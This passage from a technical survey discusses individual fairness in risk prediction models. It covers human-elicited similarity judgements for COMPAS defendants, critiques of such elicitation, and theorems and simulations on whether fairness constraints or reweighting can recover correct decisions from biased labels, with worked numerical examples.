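Each student read a description of the data and the prediction task, then judged 50 randomly chosen pairs of defendants. The screen showed each defendant's age, sex, race, juvenile and adult record, and whether the charge was a felony, but not whether police had arrested the person again. The students had to say only whether the two defendants should get equal treatment, not whether one should be treated better than the other. They received no guidance on what fairness means, so a student who believed that police arrest minorities too readily could discount minority defendants' records.

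For each student, Jung and colleagues trained a set of models on 5,829 defendants, 46% of whom had a new arrest within two years. They set η to zero, so that every pair counted in full, and varied γ from 1 (no restriction) to 0 (identical chances for linked defendants). Without restrictions, the model was wrong about 32% of defendants. The restrictions raised this to as much as 50%.

The system can always comply by using the most accurate model with probability γ and flipping a coin otherwise, which keeps every gap within γ. The error then rises linearly from 0.32 to 0.5 as γ falls to zero. For some students, the program found hardly any improvement on this tradeoff. For others, it removed most of the unequal treatment with only a slight rise in error, and the rest fell between these extremes.

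The figure of 0.5 overstates the unavoidable loss. A system that predicts that nobody will be re-arrested also treats both defendants in every pair alike, and it is wrong about only 46% of defendants. Even the most demanding set of answers therefore need not raise the error by more than 14 percentage points.

The number of pairs a student linked does not fully explain the differences. Among students who linked about 16 pairs, the error at γ = 0.3 varied by nearly 8 points. Mixing in coin flips would keep the error at that tolerance to at most about 0.45 (0.3 × 0.32 + 0.7 × 0.5), which is 13 points above the minimum, so these students' errors spanned more than half of the possible range.

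Jung and colleagues present this variation as a difference between people's conceptions of fairness. But the students judged randomly chosen pairs, and if each student saw a different set, two students with identical opinions would also have produced different constraints. For example, only one of them might have seen several pairs with very different criminal records. Everyone would have to judge the same pairs to separate differences in opinion from differences in the pairs they saw.

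The 43 students produced 1,432 constraints. If each linked pair counts once, they asked for equal treatment in two-thirds of the 2,150 pairs they saw. Jung and colleagues then treated the students as a panel, set γ to zero and varied η, which let the program violate some constraints more than others. Its error returned to the unrestricted level when the average violation was about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. A developer could restore accuracy by dropping that quarter, but it may include the constraints that some students meant as corrections for biased policing. Any such correction counts as a loss of accuracy because the study measures error against recorded re-arrests.

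Enforcing the students' answers more strictly also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, although nobody had asked for a narrower gap. The tendency was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups.

Jung and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about COMPAS itself, since the students were not people affected by such a system. They also measured error and fairness on the same records they used for training. They prove that both will be similar for new defendants when the samples of people and pairs are large enough, but a student's 50 pairs are a small sample.

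### Why conflicting pairs predicted the cost poorly

Across the 43 students, error correlated more strongly with the number of constraints (0.69) than with the number of conflicting pairs (0.489). Jung and colleagues found this surprising, because a model that treats a conflicting pair alike must be wrong about one of the two.

Those errors have little direct effect. Fifty pairs contain at most 100 of the 5,829 defendants. If a model could change its predictions for these people alone, it would have to make at most 50 errors, or 0.9 percentage points, even if all 50 pairs conflicted with the recorded outcomes. Almost all of the increase in error must therefore come from defendants the student never saw.

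Linking two defendants affects the others because the model applies one set of weights to everybody. If a student links a defendant who has no prior offences with one who has ten, the model cannot rely as heavily on prior offences for any defendant. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how well prior offences predict re-arrest across the whole dataset, and hardly at all on the outcomes of the two linked defendants. Each further link can restrict the model's use of another attribute or combination of attributes, which helps to explain why the number of constraints was the better guide to the loss.

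Recorded outcomes are also a poor sign of the predictable gap that sets the cost. Suppose two defendants have risks of re-arrest that average m and differ by g, and chance affects each of them independently. Their outcomes differ with probability

2m(1 − m) + g²/2

Two defendants who both have a 40% risk form a conflicting pair 48% of the time, and two with risks of 20% and 60% do so 56% of the time. Treating the second pair alike reduces accuracy far more, but that pair is only slightly more likely to conflict. A student with 33 links would have about 16 conflicting pairs, give or take three, from chance alone. Counting only the conflicts therefore adds noise to the number of links and gives little information about the gaps in risk.

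The difference between the two correlations is uncertain. With 43 students, the approximate 95% ranges are 0.49 to 0.82 for the higher correlation and 0.22 to 0.69 for the lower one. But the argument about predictable gaps does not depend on this sample, and is a reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

### How large a gap people accept

A yes-or-no answer about whether two defendants deserve equal treatment doesn't specify how far their scores may differ before the treatment counts as unequal. Jung and colleagues chose their tolerances themselves. Shah, whose formula for repairing scores appeared in the loan example, also asked people how large the difference could be, in two studies about COMPAS defendants.

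In one study, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. They saw each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history, and decided whether a risk assessment system should treat the two people similarly. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.549 for one group of pairs and 0.512 for the other. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If "similar" and "not similar" were equally common answers, two annotators chosen at random would have agreed on about 77% and 76% of pairs.

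Shah then took the majority answer for each pair and fitted a separate distance to these answers for each population. In the other study, 30 Black respondents judged pairs of Black defendants and 30 white respondents judged pairs of white defendants. The two defendants in each pair were close under the fitted distance. Each respondent saw 200 pairs, with a risk score for each defendant, and said whether the difference between the scores was acceptable.

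The typical Black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a gap of 0.039, and the typical white respondent a gap of 0.063. Individual respondents differed by much more than these two figures do. On a stricter measure, the gap below which a respondent accepted at least 90% of cases, the middle half of white respondents ranged from 0.035 to 0.178. Shah concludes that the averages do not establish a difference between the two panels. A difference would also be hard to interpret, because the panels judged different defendants.

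The instructions stated that the community's standard already counted each pair of defendants as similarly situated, and that the earlier phase had confirmed this. In fact, the pairs were selected using the fitted distance. A respondent who thought two defendants were not alike could express this only by accepting a large gap, which would look like tolerance of unequal treatment.

Shah used the respondents' two typical values, 0.039 and 0.063, to test how stricter standards affect accuracy. The training added a penalty whenever similar defendants' scores differed by more than a set limit. Lowering this limit from 0.10 to the respondents' values reduced the share of pairs that broke the respondents' standard from 22.1% to 3.4%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%.

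With a different form of penalty, violations fell from 31.2% to 16.1% and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, so the loss of accuracy also depends on the training method. Accuracy typically varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between the five random splits of the data. The fall of 0.9 points is somewhat larger than this, while the fall of 0.1 points is well within it. The trained models also used two COMPAS scores in place of the defendants' sex and the degree of the charge, so the distance no longer measured exactly what the respondents had judged. Shah therefore treats the tolerances in this test as fixed numbers rather than as the respondents' own standard.

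### Meeting a fairness number without fairer decisions

As noted in the loan example, Shah also removed every violation without changing any decisions, by moving all scores towards one half. The table compares this method with the stricter training. The cut-off for predicting re-arrest is 0.5. The rows for moved scores start from the model with the looser standard.

| Method | Pairs over the accepted gap | Accuracy | Squared error |
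|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the looser standard | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
| Training with the respondents' standard | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
| Scores moved halfway to 0.5 | 2.0% | 68.1% | 0.224 |
| Scores moved nine-tenths of the way to 0.5 | 0.0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

Even moving the scores halfway results in fewer violations and higher accuracy than the stricter training, but it changes nothing for the defendants if a court acts on the cut-off.

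The damage is visible only in the squared error, which is 0.244. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would produce a squared error of 0.25, so the scores have lost nearly all their value as probabilities. A judge who reads the scores themselves would see hardly any difference between defendants.

*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) shows that a system can also satisfy individual fairness while its decisions get worse for a particular group. A system that satisfies the original definition will still satisfy it after any change that doesn't widen the gap between any two people's scores.

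Suppose an employer hires everyone with a suitability score of at least 0.5. Most applicants from one group score between 0.50 and 0.59, while most others score above 0.7. Subtracting 0.1 from every score doesn't change the gap between any two applicants, but it excludes most of the first group and very few others.

Räz's "folding" attack reverses the order of scores within a chosen range. If the employer folds the range from 0.5 to 0.6, a score of 0.52 becomes 0.48 and a score of 0.58 becomes 0.42. Everyone above the range loses 0.2, so an applicant with 0.8 drops to 0.6 and still gets the job. No two applicants' scores end up further apart than before, but the better applicants from the targeted group now rank below the weaker ones. Both attacks depend on the groups having different distributions of scores, since otherwise they would harm everyone alike.

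The choice of distance can also remove the conflict between fairness and accuracy. If the data identify each person uniquely, for instance by fingerprints, and the distance treats any two people as completely unlike, every system satisfies individual fairness. A fairness graph without links has the same effect. A student in Jung and colleagues' study who answered "no" to all 50 pairs would have placed no limits on the model.

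*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives two simpler cases. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a risk program that raises everybody's score by the same amount. The people rejected or scored this way can still complain that the treatment is unfair.

Judgements that one person deserves treatment at least as good as another's would expose folding, and Räz suggests requiring systems to preserve this order. These judgements would not expose the subtraction, because it keeps everyone in the same order, but comparing the groups' hiring rates would. Minimising error discourages blanket rejection whenever the data support distinguishing between applicants.

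Because scores can be shrunk, the rule should be about decisions. Jung and colleagues' constraints limit differences in people's chances of a favourable decision, so closing those gaps changes what happens to people. In Shah's example, such a rule, applied after the cut-off, would detect the same unequal treatment before and after the scores moved.

### How much judges disagree

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had 20 people judge the same 200 defendants, which gives a clearer picture of disagreement. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury and kept the 20 who passed checks on attention and speed. For each defendant, participants rated the likelihood of a new crime within two years on a five-point scale and said whether they would grant bail. Their accuracy was 62.4%, similar to that of participants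 in two earlier studies of the same task and about six points below the models of Jung and colleagues and of Shah.

The former jurors made very different bail decisions for the same perceived risk. The table shows how often they granted bail to defendants they had placed in each risk category.

| Perceived likelihood of a new crime | Average | Least lenient juror | Most lenient juror |
|---|---|---|---|
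| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

Some of this spread may arise because people use the scale differently, since one person's "likely" can be another's "extremely likely". But a juror who releases three-quarters of the people they consider extremely likely to offend probably also weighs liberty against safety differently from other jurors, and better information about risk would not remove that difference.

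Wang and colleagues learned a distance from the risk ratings, assuming that people's judgements reflect their standard of fairness. Two of their three methods treated defendants with the same rating as similar. Wang and colleagues also paid a bonus of $0.10 for every bail decision that matched the recorded outcome and deducted the same amount for every mismatch, which gave the former jurors a reason to predict the records instead of judging what defendants deserved. A distance learned from their answers could therefore inherit label bias.

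People also disagree about pairs of defendants with nearly identical records. In an experiment from *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), 234 Americans with a university degree judged 14 pairs of defendants from Maryland. An algorithm had selected the pairs for their similar criminal histories, and a model had labelled one person in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk. In one pair, both defendants faced a violent non-felony charge and had 15 earlier arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two.

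Participants called the opposite labels fair in 54% of ratings when they saw only criminal histories. The figure was 56% when they also saw race, 54% with sex and 58% with age, and the differences were not statistically significant. These near-even splits suggest that many participants either did not accept the algorithm's definition of similarity or saw nothing wrong with a sharp dividing line between similar people.

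Some participants added comments that show how they used each attribute. In 11 of the 13 comments on race, participants said that it should not matter or did not affect their answer. Participants mentioned age in 66 comments, and in 41 of these they used it to defend the different labels, often arguing that a younger person is less mature and has more years in which to offend. Others used age to argue for equal labels, since an older defendant's conviction might be decades old.

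Only 6% of participants thought a model should use race as an input. Whether race should help decide who counts as similar is a different question, but this result suggests that many people would object to a fairness graph that ranks defendants separately by race, as the one in the PFR test did.

### Whether there is a similarity to discover

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that such disagreement is more than a practical problem, because the similarity of two people is an "essentially contested" idea, with several legitimate and sometimes conflicting interpretations. They criticise Dwork and colleagues for describing the best available distance as one "agreed upon by society", because this phrase obscures how hard it is to choose which interpretation to measure.

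The objection matters when researchers combine conflicting answers. If judges share one idea of similarity but sometimes apply it carelessly, more answers bring the average closer to that idea. But if half of a panel compares only criminal records and the other half also makes allowances for a violent childhood, more answers give a precise average of two standards, which may be a rule that nobody on the panel would defend. Shah's majority votes have this weakness because the fitted distance doesn't reflect the minority's answers.

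The easier questions described earlier, about whether one person is closer to a second or to a third, do not avoid the problem. Ilvento assumes a single arbiter, or several who agree on everything, and requires them to be free of explicit bias. A more relaxed version lets arbiters give slightly inaccurate distances and call some comparisons too close to decide. Olson and colleagues allow for random mistakes but also assume one true distance. Neither method allows for two judges who are both consistent but hold different standards.

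The people asked to compare defendants can also share a mistake. Fleisher points to psychological evidence of implicit bias, which a larger panel would not cancel out. Fleisher adds that someone has to decide which attributes are relevant before comparing people, and that this decision is already a moral judgement about fairness. Individual fairness therefore cannot define fairness, although Fleisher accepts it as one tool among several.

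Some considerations may have no common scale. Fleisher tests for this by asking whether a small improvement settles a difficult choice. Suppose a judge cannot rank defendant A, who has a long but old record, against defendant B, who has a short but recent one, and answers that they deserve the same treatment. The judge gives the same answer when A has one fewer conviction. Strict equality would then require the system to treat both versions of A like B, and therefore like each other, although the judge thinks the version with fewer convictions deserves better. The answer "any treatment is acceptable" in Jung and colleagues' framework avoids this problem, but it also places no limit on how much better the system may treat one defendant than the other.

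Supporters of elicitation can reply that it makes the dispute public. Every model that predicts re-arrest already treats some people alike and others differently, usually because of choices that outsiders don't see. A defendant or a legislator can read and challenge a list of pairs with the judges' answers. Räz grants that making choices about fairness explicit has merit. Jacobs and Wallach themselves want people to debate values openly instead of hiding them in mathematics, where those affected have less chance to take part.

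The reply works best when the method keeps the disagreement visible. The weights in Jung and colleagues' framework record how many judges want each constraint, and different judges need not be consistent with one another. But someone still has to choose the panel and decide how much weight a minority gets. Shah likewise concludes that questions can reveal each community's standard, but that reconciling standards that apply at the same time remains a moral choice.

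A yes-or-no answer also leaves out the judge's reasons. One student may say two defendants deserve the same treatment because they seem equally likely to reoffend, another because police arrest one of them more readily, and a third because one had a harder start in life. Evidence about later offences could refute the first reason, and evidence about policing could refute the second, but neither would refute the third. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) collected reasons along with judgements by interviewing people with a stake in such a system while they explored its data and predictions. Interviews take longer than yes-or-no questions, but they can show whether a judge who disagrees with the records thinks that the records are wrong or that the outcome should not determine who deserves the same treatment.

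## A proof that a fairness constraint can recover correct decisions from biased labels

In the loan example, treating two profiles alike reduced the true error because the lender's files were missing half of one profile's repayments. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved a similar but general result for equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in every group. Under certain conditions, choosing the most accurate rule on the biased data, subject to equal opportunity, gives the most accurate rule on the true outcomes. Equal opportunity is a group fairness constraint, so the theorem does not cover individual fairness or involve judgements about pairs of people.

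### The setting and the conditions

The population has an advantaged group A, whose data are accurate, and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the population. Each group has an ideal rule, the most accurate yes-or-no rule that uses people's attributes. The two ideal rules may differ, for instance because a test score means something different in each group. If one rule suited both groups, a developer could learn it from A's data alone. In an experiment from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data was preferable when even a small share of its positive labels had been flipped.

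Blum and Stangl assume that each group's ideal rule approves the same share p of that group. They also assume that each person's true outcome contradicts the ideal rule by chance with the same probability η, which is below one half (and unrelated to the η in the study of students' judgements). People the rule approves therefore have a positive outcome with probability 1 − η, and people it refuses have one with probability η. Together, these assumptions imply that the groups have equal true base rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates.

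Bias can then affect B's data in two ways. People can be missing: each positive case stays in the data with probability β₊ and each negative case with probability β₋. Labels can also be wrong: each positive case that stays appears as a negative with probability ν (nu), as might happen if a prejudiced manager had scored the applications. The theorem holds if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

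and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The upper inequality means the ideal rules make fewer errors on the biased data than refusing everybody, and the lower one means they make fewer than approving everybody. Both are easier to satisfy when B is small and luck matters little. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold no matter how many positive cases are missing or mislabelled, as long as some remain. The developer doesn't need to know how severe the bias is, but the theorem assumes unlimited data and a developer who may use group membership.

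### A worked case

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The ideal rules approve half of each group, and η is 0.2. No applicants are missing from the records, but the records show half of group B's repayments as defaults.

| Applicants | Number | Truly repaid | Repaid according to the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ideal rule approves | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| A, ideal rule refuses | 400 | 80 | 80 |
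| B, ideal rule approves | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| B, ideal rule refuses | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The next table compares four possible policies. The true positive rate is the share of recorded repayers whom the lender approves. Equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same in both groups.

| Policy | True positive rate in the files, A and B | Errors against the files | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule for A, refuse all of B | 0.80 and 0 | 210 | 260 |
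| Ideal rules for both groups | 0.80 and 0.80 | 230 | 200 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 and 0 | 450 | 500 |
| Approve everyone | 1 and 1 | 550 | 500 |

A lender that tries only to match its files refuses everyone in B. Under equal opportunity, it could refuse all of B's recorded repayers only by refusing all of A's too, which would add many errors because A is large. Among the policies that satisfy equal opportunity, the ideal rules make the fewest errors against the files. Compared with the unrestricted policy, they raise the lender's measured error from 21% to 23% but lower its true error from 26% to 20%.

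The protection depends on A's size. Suppose each group has 500 people and 90% of B's repayments are missing from the files. Judged against the files, the ideal rules then make 335 errors and refusing everyone makes 275, so the lender refuses everyone. It makes 500 true errors, but would have made only 350 if it had ignored equal opportunity and refused only B. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

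### Why the proof works

The proof first shows that the ideal rules satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data. The bias affects B's positive cases at random, regardless of whether the ideal rule approves them. In the worked case, the bias hides 40 of the 80 repayers whom the ideal rule approves and 10 of the 20 whom it refuses. The rule still approves 80% of the remaining repayers, the same share as in group A.

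In any other pair of rules that satisfies equal opportunity, each rule can depart from the ideal by refusing people it should approve, by approving people it should refuse, or both. If a rule does both, the developer can undo some of each in a proportion that leaves its true positive rate unchanged. The revised rule approves just as many positive cases and fewer negative ones, so it makes fewer errors even on the biased data. Repeating this leaves each rule with only one kind of departure. Equal opportunity then requires the two groups' rules to depart in the same direction and to the same extent.

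Finally, the number of errors changes linearly as this shared departure grows, so the minimum lies at one end. The possible ends are the ideal rules, refusing everyone, and approving everyone. Under the two inequalities, the ideal rules make the fewest errors of the three.

### Why other group rules succeed less broadly

Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, which mislabelling distorts by recording hidden repayers as defaulters. In the worked case, the ideal rules approve 80 of A's 400 recorded defaulters (20%) and 60 of B's 150 (40%), so they violate equalised odds. If some of B's positive cases are missing but none are mislabelled, the false positive rates stay correct, and equalised odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

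Requiring equal selection rates fails to recover the ideal rule when positive cases are missing from the data. In an example by Blum and Stangl, half of each group is qualified, luck plays no role, and half of B's qualified members are missing. Of every 100 people in B, the data then contain 25 who are qualified and 50 who are not. The ideal rule selects a third of these 75 but half of group A, so it violates equal selection rates on the biased data.

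Blum and Stangl see similar limitations when labels are wrong, but mislabelling alone removes nobody from the data. In the worked case, the ideal rules still select half of each group, so they satisfy the requirement of equal selection rates. Favier and colleagues make the more general point that label bias does not change the gap in selection rates that a developer measures for a given model, whereas leaving people out of the data does. They use this to explain earlier simulations by Wick and colleagues, in which methods that equalised selection rates coped with label bias but failed when people were missing from the data.

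*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives conditions under which requiring equal selection rates recovers the ideal rules. If nobody is missing from the data, these reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity. But the published inequalities also hold in Blum and Stangl's example with missing people, where the ideal rules have unequal selection rates on the biased data and so violate the constraint. A developer would therefore also have to check that the ideal rules satisfy the constraint on the biased data.

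### What an individual version would need

Treating linked individuals alike can also recover the correct decisions if the links join people with equal true prospects. In the worked case, applicants are "strong" if the ideal rules approve them and "weak" otherwise. Suppose a judge links B's strong applicants to A's strong ones, and B's weak applicants to A's weak ones. Of the 500 strong applicants, 360 are recorded as having repaid, compared with 90 of the 500 weak ones. A lender that must treat linked people alike approves all the strong applicants and refuses all the weak ones, as the ideal rules do.

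More generally, take a set of linked people who all have the true repayment rate q, and let s be the share of them who belong to B. The files show a repayment rate of

q(1 − sν)

If q is above one half, the lender makes the right decision as long as this recorded rate is also above one half, which requires

sν < 1 − 1/(2q)

For q = 0.8 the limit is 0.375, and the worked case has sν = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If nobody is missing, Blum and Stangl's conditions reduce to the same inequality, with s = r and q = 1 − η. Correct links and equal opportunity therefore tolerate the same amount of mislabelling in their setting.

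Links have an advantage over equal opportunity when true base rates differ. Suppose only 30 of B's 200 applicants are strong. The ideal rule for B then approves 24 of the 58 people who truly repay, or 41%, compared with 80% in A. Equal opportunity requires these rates to be equal, so it excludes the ideal rules even if the records are perfect. Correct links still lead to the right decisions, because they compare individuals and do not assume that the groups are equal overall.

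Links demand much more of the judge than equal opportunity does. Equal opportunity requires an assumption about two groups, but links require the judge to know which individuals have equal prospects, even though the records that would normally show this are biased. Even correct links recover only the correct decisions, not the true repayment rates. The strong applicants would all score 0.72, although their true repayment rate is 0.80.

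### What mistaken links do

The benefit of the links shrinks gradually as the judge makes more random mistakes. In the earlier case with 100 strong and 100 weak applicants in B, true errors rise from 200 to 212 if the judge links a tenth of B's strong applicants to weak A applicants and a tenth of B's weak applicants to strong A applicants. If half of the links are wrong in this way, they are no better than chance, and true errors reach 260, as many as without any links.

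This assumes that each B applicant is linked to only one kind of A applicant. If the judge links even one B applicant to both a strong and a weak A applicant, the links connect all 1,000 people, and strict equality requires the same decision for all of them. The files record more defaults than repayments, so the lender refuses everyone and makes 500 true errors. PFR does not require strict equality, so it is less sensitive to one bad link.

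A mistake that affects the whole ranking can make links more harmful than the bias they were meant to correct. Suppose that only 30 B applicants are strong, but the judge assumes the groups are equal and links the top half of B to the top half of A. The lender then approves 70 weak B applicants and makes 242 true errors. Without links it would refuse all of B and make 218, and under the ideal rules it would make 200. The fairness graph for the COMPAS defendants also linked equal ranks, so whether it helped in this sense depends on whether true risk was distributed similarly across the racial groups.

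### How far the theorem stretches

Sharma and Deshpande proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when luck affects everyone equally. They also let the chance that a person's outcome contradicts the ideal rule vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds a limit δ below one half and the groups still have equal base rates. The same two inequalities, with δ in place of η, then guarantee recovery.

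Their proof uses the fact that this kind of bias preserves the order of people within B. If q is a person's true chance of a positive outcome and c is β₋/β₊, the chance according to the biased data is

(1 − ν)q / [(1 − c)q + c]

In the worked case, c is 1, and the true chances of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.4 and 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 refuses both kinds of B applicant, but any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.4 separates them correctly. Equal opportunity leads the developer to lower B's cut-off into this range without knowing ν.

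In practice, many people have chances close to one half, where a small error in the cut-off changes the decision. Sharma and Deshpande handle this by letting the ideal rule abstain, at a penalty of δ per person, when someone's chance lies between δ and 1 − δ. Suppose the two inequalities hold and the ideal rule satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on. Then, for any distribution of people, the rule learned under equal opportunity makes the same decisions for them as the ideal rule. A smaller δ makes the inequalities easier to meet but leaves more people without this guarantee. With δ = 0.2, for example, the guarantee covers nobody whose chance is between 20% and 80%.

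Another version applies when developers can choose only from a limited family of rules, such as weighted sums of attributes. The best rule in the family must satisfy equal opportunity and remain the best when people's chances change slightly. Let ε be the amount of change it can withstand. If nobody is missing from the data, ε must be at least rν, which is 0.1 in the worked case. Sharma and Deshpande also studied bias that recurs with each round of data collection, and found that recovery can become impossible after a limited number of rounds.

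### Simulations with limited data and other biases

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues tested the theory in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022). They simulated people, added bias to the training data and compared the resulting decisions with those of the ideal rule. Their fairness constraint was equalised odds, which should work when positive cases are missing. The minority was 20% of the population, η was 0.4, and the model was a logistic regression with seven parameters. These values satisfy Blum and Stangl's conditions no matter how many positive cases are missing.

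How often the fairness-constrained model agreed with the ideal rule on test cases depended strongly on the amount of data. The figures are averages over 50 runs and all levels of bias.

| People in the training data | Agreement with the ideal rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 people and 90% of the minority's positive cases missing, agreement with the ideal rule within the minority was only about 64%. With 3,000 people, the model without a fairness constraint was closer to the ideal rule when at most 20% of these cases were missing. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that many applications have too little data, or too little bias, for the constraint to help. Their value of η makes the task unusually hard because four in ten outcomes contradict the ideal rule. The constraint would probably need less data if outcomes were more predictable.

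Unequal base rates caused larger failures, even with 30,000 people. When the ideal rule approved 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the constrained model matched it in only 42% of minority cases, below the 50% expected from a coin flip. The ideal rule has a true positive rate of about 86% in the majority and 60% in the minority, so any method that enforces equal true positive rates must make some decisions that differ from it.

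Agreement also fell when Akpinar and colleagues gave the minority a different rate of label errors from the majority. This is consistent with the theorem, because Blum and Stangl had already shown that equalised odds fails under label bias, and the simulation did not test equal opportunity alone. Deleting 99% of the minority at random reduced agreement within the minority to 69%. Setting one of the three attributes to zero for the entire minority reduced it to 64%, although smaller amounts of missing information had little effect.

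### Measuring accuracy on ideal data

As noted in the loan example, Dutta and colleagues prove that ideal data without a trade-off always exist. They conclude that developers should measure accuracy on such data. Unlike Blum and Stangl, they assume that the labels are correct but that the attributes separate positive from negative cases less clearly in the disadvantaged group.

In an example by Dutta and colleagues, qualified people in both groups score 4 on average on an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. All scores have a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, with error rates of 2.3% and 6.7%. A cut-off of 2 for both groups satisfies equal opportunity, because 2.3% of qualified people in each group fail. But it raises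 the disadvantaged group's error rate to 9.1%, because 16% of its unqualified members pass.

In this example, the ideal data that Dutta and colleagues construct would lower the average score of the disadvantaged group's unqualified members from 1 to 0. The groups would then look the same, and a cut-off of 2 would be both fair and as accurate as possible. But nothing in the observed data shows that these people's true average is 0. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ideal distributions are not unique without further assumptions, so they suggest choosing one close to the observed data.

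Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, object that there is no known efficient way to find the closest ideal data as Dutta and colleagues propose, and that the result does not guarantee fairness by the usual measures. They call data ideal if the best rule is exactly fair however a developer weighs false positives against false negatives. For bell-shaped scores, this requires both groups to have the same base rate, the same ratio of spreads and the same standardised gap between positive and negative cases. They give efficient methods for finding the closest data that meet these requirements.

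Different ideal data can support different decisions. In the exam example, moving the disadvantaged group's averages from 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 4.5 also meets the requirements of Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, and it is a smaller change than moving one average from 1 to 0. The best cut-off on these data is the developer's original 2.5 rather than 2. A high score on ideal data is therefore weak evidence for a decision rule unless we have independent reasons to believe those data describe the world. Blum and Stangl avoid this problem by fixing the true outcomes and the type of bias before asking whether a fairness rule helps.

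Dutta and colleagues also propose collecting more information, a remedy that does not require imagined data. Suppose the disadvantaged group takes another exam with independent scores, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. The lowest possible error rate then falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. Extra information helps whenever it adds to what can be learned about the outcome from the existing attributes.

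### Reweighting the data

A developer can change how much each training case counts instead of restricting the model. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness rule exactly, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as possible given some amount of unfairness. They consider this reasonable when the people who assign labels try to be accurate but have biases. If the assumption holds, suitably weighting each case makes training on the biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones, apart from a change in how often different kinds of people appear.

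Their method finds the weights by repeatedly training a model, measuring how far it violates the fairness rule, and adjusting the weights. If the model selects too few people from B, the method gives more weight to positive cases from B and less to negative ones. It does not change the labels, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage because a court might regard training on altered labels as using falsified data.

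When the fairness rule is equal selection rates, these weights multiply the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everybody in a group. In the worked case, the recorded odds of repayment among B's strong applicants are 40 to 60, and the true odds are 80 to 20, six times as high. Among B's weak applicants, the true odds are only 2.25 times as high as the recorded odds. No single factor corrects both, so the weights cannot recover the true probabilities. They can still recover the correct decisions, because any factor between 1.5 and 9 puts the strong applicants above even odds and the weak ones below.

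Blum and Stangl propose a simpler version, which weights B's positive cases so that B's ratio of positive to negative cases matches A's. In the worked case the factor is 3, which is within the required range. The method fails if negative cases are also missing. Suppose B has 60 qualified and 180 unqualified people, the data omit 120 of the unqualified, and half of the qualified appear as unqualified. The data then show 30 positive cases among 120 people, the same 25% as in the full population, so the method changes nothing. But a rule that refuses everyone in B fits these data exactly as well as the ideal rule.

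*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) takes a more explicit approach. The developer writes down how they think the bias arose and includes this mechanism in the model. In a test on photographs of faces, the method brought group differences closer to those in a cleaned set of labels. Correcting for one attribute was not enough, because other attributes related to the protected one also influenced the labels.

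### A test for claims of label bias

All these methods rely on assumptions about unobserved true outcomes, but biased data can sometimes refute those assumptions. Favier and colleagues derive a test of the claim that the groups have equal true base rates and that label bias alone explains the gap in their recorded rates. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true outcome.

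Under the claim, the common true base rate π has to satisfy the following condition in every group:

1 − (share of negatives) / (highest share of negatives in any profile) ≤ π ≤ (share of positives) / (highest share of positives in any profile)

A profile is a set of people with the same attributes. All these shares come from the biased data. An extreme case explains the upper limit. If everyone with some profile has a positive label, the bias cannot have been turning that group's positives into negatives, because some of these labels would then be negative. The group's true base rate therefore cannot be higher than its recorded one. If no value of π fits every group, the claim is false.

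Favier and colleagues illustrate the test with two invented datasets of job candidates. The table gives the number of positive labels and the number of candidates with each degree.

| | Men, dataset 1 | Women, dataset 1 | Men, dataset 2 | Women, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
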